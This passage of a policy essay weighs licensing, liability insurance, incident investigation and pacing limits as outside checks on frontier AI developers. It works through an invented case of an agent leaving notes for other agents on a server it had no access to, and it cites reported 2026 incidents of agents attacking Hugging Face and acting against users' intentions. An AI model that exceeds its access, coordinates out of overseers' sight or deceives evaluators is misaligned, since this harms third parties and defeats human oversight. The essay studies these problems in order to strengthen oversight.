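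California's investigation gives both sides some support. The count of more than 80 losses of control apparently came out because the state asked, which is more than voluntary disclosure had produced. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If so, the subpoenas were not enough to get the details, and the state had to sue. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative.

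Discovery has limits too. It covers only material relevant to the case, a judge may keep trade secrets sealed, and Myrow warns that a settlement before trial could leave much of the evidence hidden. Discovery also comes late, since any trial would probably examine models that OpenAI had already replaced.

The reply seems stronger for serious disputes, and the objection stronger for routine paperwork. A framework filed with the state is unlikely to stop an executive who wants to launch. But an executive who knows that a court may later read the internal warnings has more reason to take them seriously, or at least to record why the company went ahead. That effect depends on the state having people who can understand the records. Jenner & Block reported in 2025 that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". They would be investigating companies that employ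 many of the world's best-qualified people in the field.

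## Which constraints would not depend on the company's own judgement?

A structural constraint is a limit that a developer cannot waive on its own. The laws in force by late 2026 contain few such constraints that apply before a model has done harm. Four proposals would add more: licensing, liability backed by compulsory insurance, independent investigation of incidents, and agreed limits on the pace of development.

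An invented case makes them easier to compare. In March, a developer is using an unreleased agent to write research code. The company plans to launch the model in the autumn. An engineer notices that the agent has left notes for other agents on a server it had no permission to use. Nobody outside the company has been harmed, and the team wants to carry on. OpenAI was in roughly this position in May 2026, two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that no US federal framework requires independent assessment of the risks from such internal use.

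### Licensing

A licensing authority decides whether a company may train, use or release a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants a system modelled on the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The government, or private testers it authorises and inspects, would examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

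Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the essay, the rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

This is closer to a veto than to a licence. A true licence would make the company wait until the authority approves, whereas a veto lets it go ahead unless the authority says no. The difference matters most when test results are ambiguous, as they were for Astra in early August, because a hesitant official would hold up the model under a licence but let it through under a veto.

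Both documents deal mainly with release, so they would not apply to the agent in the example until the autumn. Amodei has since widened his proposal. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he now wants companies to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and again when they start using it internally, and he wants officials to have the power to stop either. Under this wider proposal, the authority could order the company to switch off the agent in March. But the company would have written its assessment before the agent left any notes, so the authority would act only if someone told it what the engineer had seen.

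It would also have to recognise the notes as a danger, and a few notes on a server are much less alarming than a plane crash. The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX until three days after the second crash, more than four months after the first.

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and says Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own policy. He writes that if a company sets rigid requirements for future models, 95% of its compliance work may go to requirements that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Anthropic can revise its policy in weeks, but a legislature may take years to change a law. Lawmakers could set broad goals and leave the tests to an agency, which would keep the rules current but give officials more discretion.

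The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory assessments and tests but doubts that they would constrain companies. He doesn't know how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and has a separate one "for real", so officials might see only the one written for them.

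### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under liability law, people harmed by a model can sue its developer, and a court decides what the developer must pay. No official has to decide in advance whether the model is safe. Companies can foresee these lawsuits, so they expect to bear a larger share of a disaster's cost than they would without liability.

Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside regulation. In a passage that Zvi quotes, he argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI law should not protect them. He rejects the view that liability alone could ensure safety. Zvi agrees, because "the incentives do not line up". One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it owns.

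Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap. In the earlier invented example, a launch carried a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster, the company stood to lose $5 billion of that, and delay cost $200 million. Suppose the law also makes the company buy $20 billion of cover for other people's losses. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit,

premium for this launch = 1% × $20 billion = $200 million

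company's own expected loss = 1% × $5 billion = $50 million

Launching now costs the company $250 million, so it prefers to wait. The insurance lowers the company's threshold for waiting from a 4% chance of disaster to a 0.8% chance.

This works only if the insurer prices each launch separately. If the premium is the same every year, a launch doesn't raise it, and the cover may make managers less careful. The insurer therefore has to know what the company is about to do and how risky it is. It would need much the same access as an outside evaluator, but it would lose money by being too lenient.

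An insurer would also have very little data. Five developers operating for ten years without a catastrophe would provide only 50 company-years. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 6% a year, so a fair annual premium for $20 billion of cover could be anything from almost nothing to $1.2 billion. A single flaw in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, which would make the risk hard to spread.

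American nuclear law offers a partial answer by requiring all reactor operators to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if an accident at any reactor causes damage beyond that coverage. This gives each operator a financial reason to care how the others behave. But the law also caps their total liability, so losses above the cap fall on victims or the government.

In the March case, nobody has suffered harm, so nobody can sue for damages. The insurer could still act if its contract required the company to report such signs. It might raise the premium or suspend the cover. If the law prohibited running frontier agents without cover, suspension would force the company to switch the agent off. Otherwise, fear of future lawsuits would have to restrain the company.

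Ordinary damages also don't reflect how much worse a near miss could have been. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, so compensation alone would cost OpenAI little. Courts could add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company recklessly risked a much larger one, but they would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened.

### Independent incident investigation

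When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can demand records and testimony, and looks for causes instead of deciding who should pay. It can't ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the FAA or the manufacturer decides whether to follow them.

METR called for something similar after the attack on Hugging Face, though without the legal powers. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains, companies would keep systematic records of incidents, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. They would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances.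 They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's remedy would address it.

To do this, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. When METR visited OpenAI, the company had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, so the investigators could not put it in a similar situation and watch what it did. A board with legal powers could order a company to preserve such a model securely and let investigators run it.

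A board also has to learn that an incident has occurred. EU law already requires companies to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of this duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the break-in at the Australian health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

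A broad definition would bring in too many cases. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If one team could complete four full investigations a year, a board would need 11 teams to investigate all 44 in that time. A board would have to choose which incidents to investigate, and it might consider the March notes too minor.

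Even if it took the case, it could not switch off the agent. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The results might still arrive in time for the next model. An investigation in May, for example, might have revealed what OpenAI did not learn about its training until after the July attack.

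Investigation can also conflict with liability. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Victims can use the facts the board collects, but they have to prove fault themselves.

### Agreed limits on pace

More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. According to the text in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This is more cautious than the demand to slow down that some press reports described. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that signatories he had spoken to wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

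One company can't easily slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. An agreement helps only if cheating is likely to be discovered. Suppose breaking it is worth $1 billion to a company and the penalty is $3 billion. The company has a financial reason to comply only if its chance of getting caught is above one in three.

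Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes starting with embedded evaluators who would verify what each company does. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. He warns that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but argues that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

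By November he had a more specific rule. Mynavi News reports that developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with a large gain in capability to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. The figures below are invented, and they assume that each generation of models helps build the next and that no progress happens during the wait.

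| Research time per generation | Generations a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |

A 14-day wait changes little at the slowest speed. It has its largest effect once AI has made research very fast, which fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The effect would be smaller than the table shows, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

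In the March case, the waiting period would keep the agent away from research on more capable models if the company had just trained it. Anthropic exempts safety work, so the agent might still leave notes on a server during that work, though staff would have more time to find them. The rule would no longer apply to the agent after the waiting period.

An older proposal ties the limit to test results instead of dates. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out four versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test models and pause if they have dangerous capabilities. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. This would prevent the companies from overtaking a rival that had to stop, but one careless company could halt them all. None of the four versions would help in March unless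 the agent also failed a test.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement that preserves everyone's position. Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this objection, since it would give the decisions to public agencies or to third parties they license. Amodei also wrote, in a line Zvi quotes, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

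### What would happen in March

| | Licensing | Liability with insurance | Incident investigation | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Start of training, internal use or release | Harm, or for an insurer a change in risk | A serious enough incident | A large gain in capability, or a failed test |
| Who decides | Licensing authority | Court or insurer | Investigation board | Agency or parties to the agreement |
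| Information needed | Test results and reports from inside | Evidence of harm and fault; estimates of risk | Logs, models, training data, interviews | Training dates and records of how staff use each model |
| Likely speed | Days to months | Years in court, possibly days for an insurer | Weeks or months | Immediate if the rule is automatic |
| Could it stop the agent? | Yes, if it covers internal use | Only if cover is compulsory and the insurer can suspend it | No | Only for some work, during the wait |
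| Internal functions it relies on | Evaluation, monitoring, compliance reporting | Risk management and record-keeping | Logging, preservation of evidence, protection of staff who speak up | Access control and usage logs |

In every column, the outcome depends on whether the outside body learns what the engineer observed. If no monitor records the notes, or a manager decides that they don't matter, the authority, the insurer and the board won't know about them. An embedded evaluator might notice them independently, but only with access to that team's work. An outside body therefore first needs the company to have a duty to report early signs, defined to include attempts as well as damage.

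None of these bodies could safely replace the staff who watch the agent, because only those staff can stop it within minutes. Outsiders could contribute more when the company wants to restart work. A licence could require staff to halt work after unauthorised communication between agents and to get the authority's approval before restarting. The company could then no longer decide alone, as OpenAI did in 2026, that its repair was good enough.

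### Can outsiders judge well enough?

Regulators would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies. Amodei's suggestion that they license private testers would ease the shortage, but they would still need to know enough to recognise a bad tester. Even a less expert regulator could have caught the most basic failures of 2026, such as the unchecked test network.

Even an expert regulator's rules can go out of date. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that the definitions in many AI bills may not cover future models. For example, better training methods may one day produce a dangerous model with less computing power than Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A small laboratory that built such a model could also fall below the financial threshold.

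Critics suspect that those thresholds, which are meant to protect small companies, protect large ones instead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that frontier developers will write the rules and keep out competitors who can't afford as many lawyers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The direct cost of testing is a weak argument for this, because a company that crosses the threshold by spending $1 billion on research could pay for a $1 million audit with 0.1% of that. A long delay would be a heavier burden on a newcomer, which has no older model to sell in the meantime. The concern about who writes the rules is also reasonable, because one of the leading developers drafted this proposal.

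Le Pogam also calls the regulator a single point of failure and complains that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would control AI. That is not quite fair, because in the earlier essay Amodei limits the blocking power to the four risks and asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. But the details of those protections would matter a great deal, because an official who can stop a model can also threaten to stop it for reasons unrelated to the four risks.

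Officials might also be too permissive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A licensing authority that answered to a government with this view might approve nearly everything. Governments also have economic reasons to be permissive, as roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. Courts are harder for a president to direct, which is one reason to keep liability even where a regulator exists.

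### If rivals abroad carry on

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that size, and a year's delay would use up all of it. American regulators could therefore impose short delays without China's agreement, but long ones would probably need it.

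Amodei wants to pursue that agreement while keeping export controls on advanced chips. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that these aims conflict, because China has less reason to accept a deal if it expects the United States to hold back its AI industry anyway. LawAI proposes that the United States offer to lift the restrictions in exchange for limits on both sides. This would give China an incentive to agree, but it would also remove much of the United States' protection if China then cheated. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* newspaper described Amodei's original plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

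The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement before they need one. Inspectors might be able to detect a large training run, because it needs a data centre full of chips and a lot of electricity. They would find it much harder to prove that nobody was using a new model to improve the next one, because the same computers could be doing permitted work. A waiting period may therefore be easier to enforce within one country, where evaluators can read the logs, than between rival states.

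### Wide release or a full halt

Some people think all four proposals give too much power to a few institutions. Altman and Pachocki have argued that a safer future is one in which "power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times. They want society to build resilience to disruption caused by AI, and compare this to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The comparison also supports their critics, since governments made many of those measures compulsory and require drivers to have licences and, in most places, insurance.

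*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes a more thorough case for resilience. It predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people will stay in control without drastic intervention. If so, policies designed for uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse. The incidents of 2026 weaken the assumption that developers already have their agents under control, though they don't show whether the forecast is right.

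Resilience is useful whoever is right. Anthropic's framework includes resilience measures such as screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks and repairing the software that critical services use. But Anthropic concedes that plans for loss of control are less developed. In the March case, better-defended computers elsewhere would limit what the agent could break into. Wide release wouldn't help directly, because nobody outside the company is using the model yet.

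Others think that even strict oversight is too little and that companies should stop. Their argument is strongest for systems that may deceive their examiners, because a well-meaning regulator could approve one because of misleading tests and might have no chance to correct the mistake. Supporters of this view can also point out that pacing has not stopped new releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same month it announced its training delay, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

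Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be developed safely. Zvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes it can, or how he would find out in time if he were wrong. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would separate the worry about China from the claim that AI can be built safely.

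A ban on training would not by itself switch off the agent in March, because the company has already trained it. The ban would also have to cover companies' internal use of existing models, and inspectors would need many of the same logs and staff reports to enforce it.
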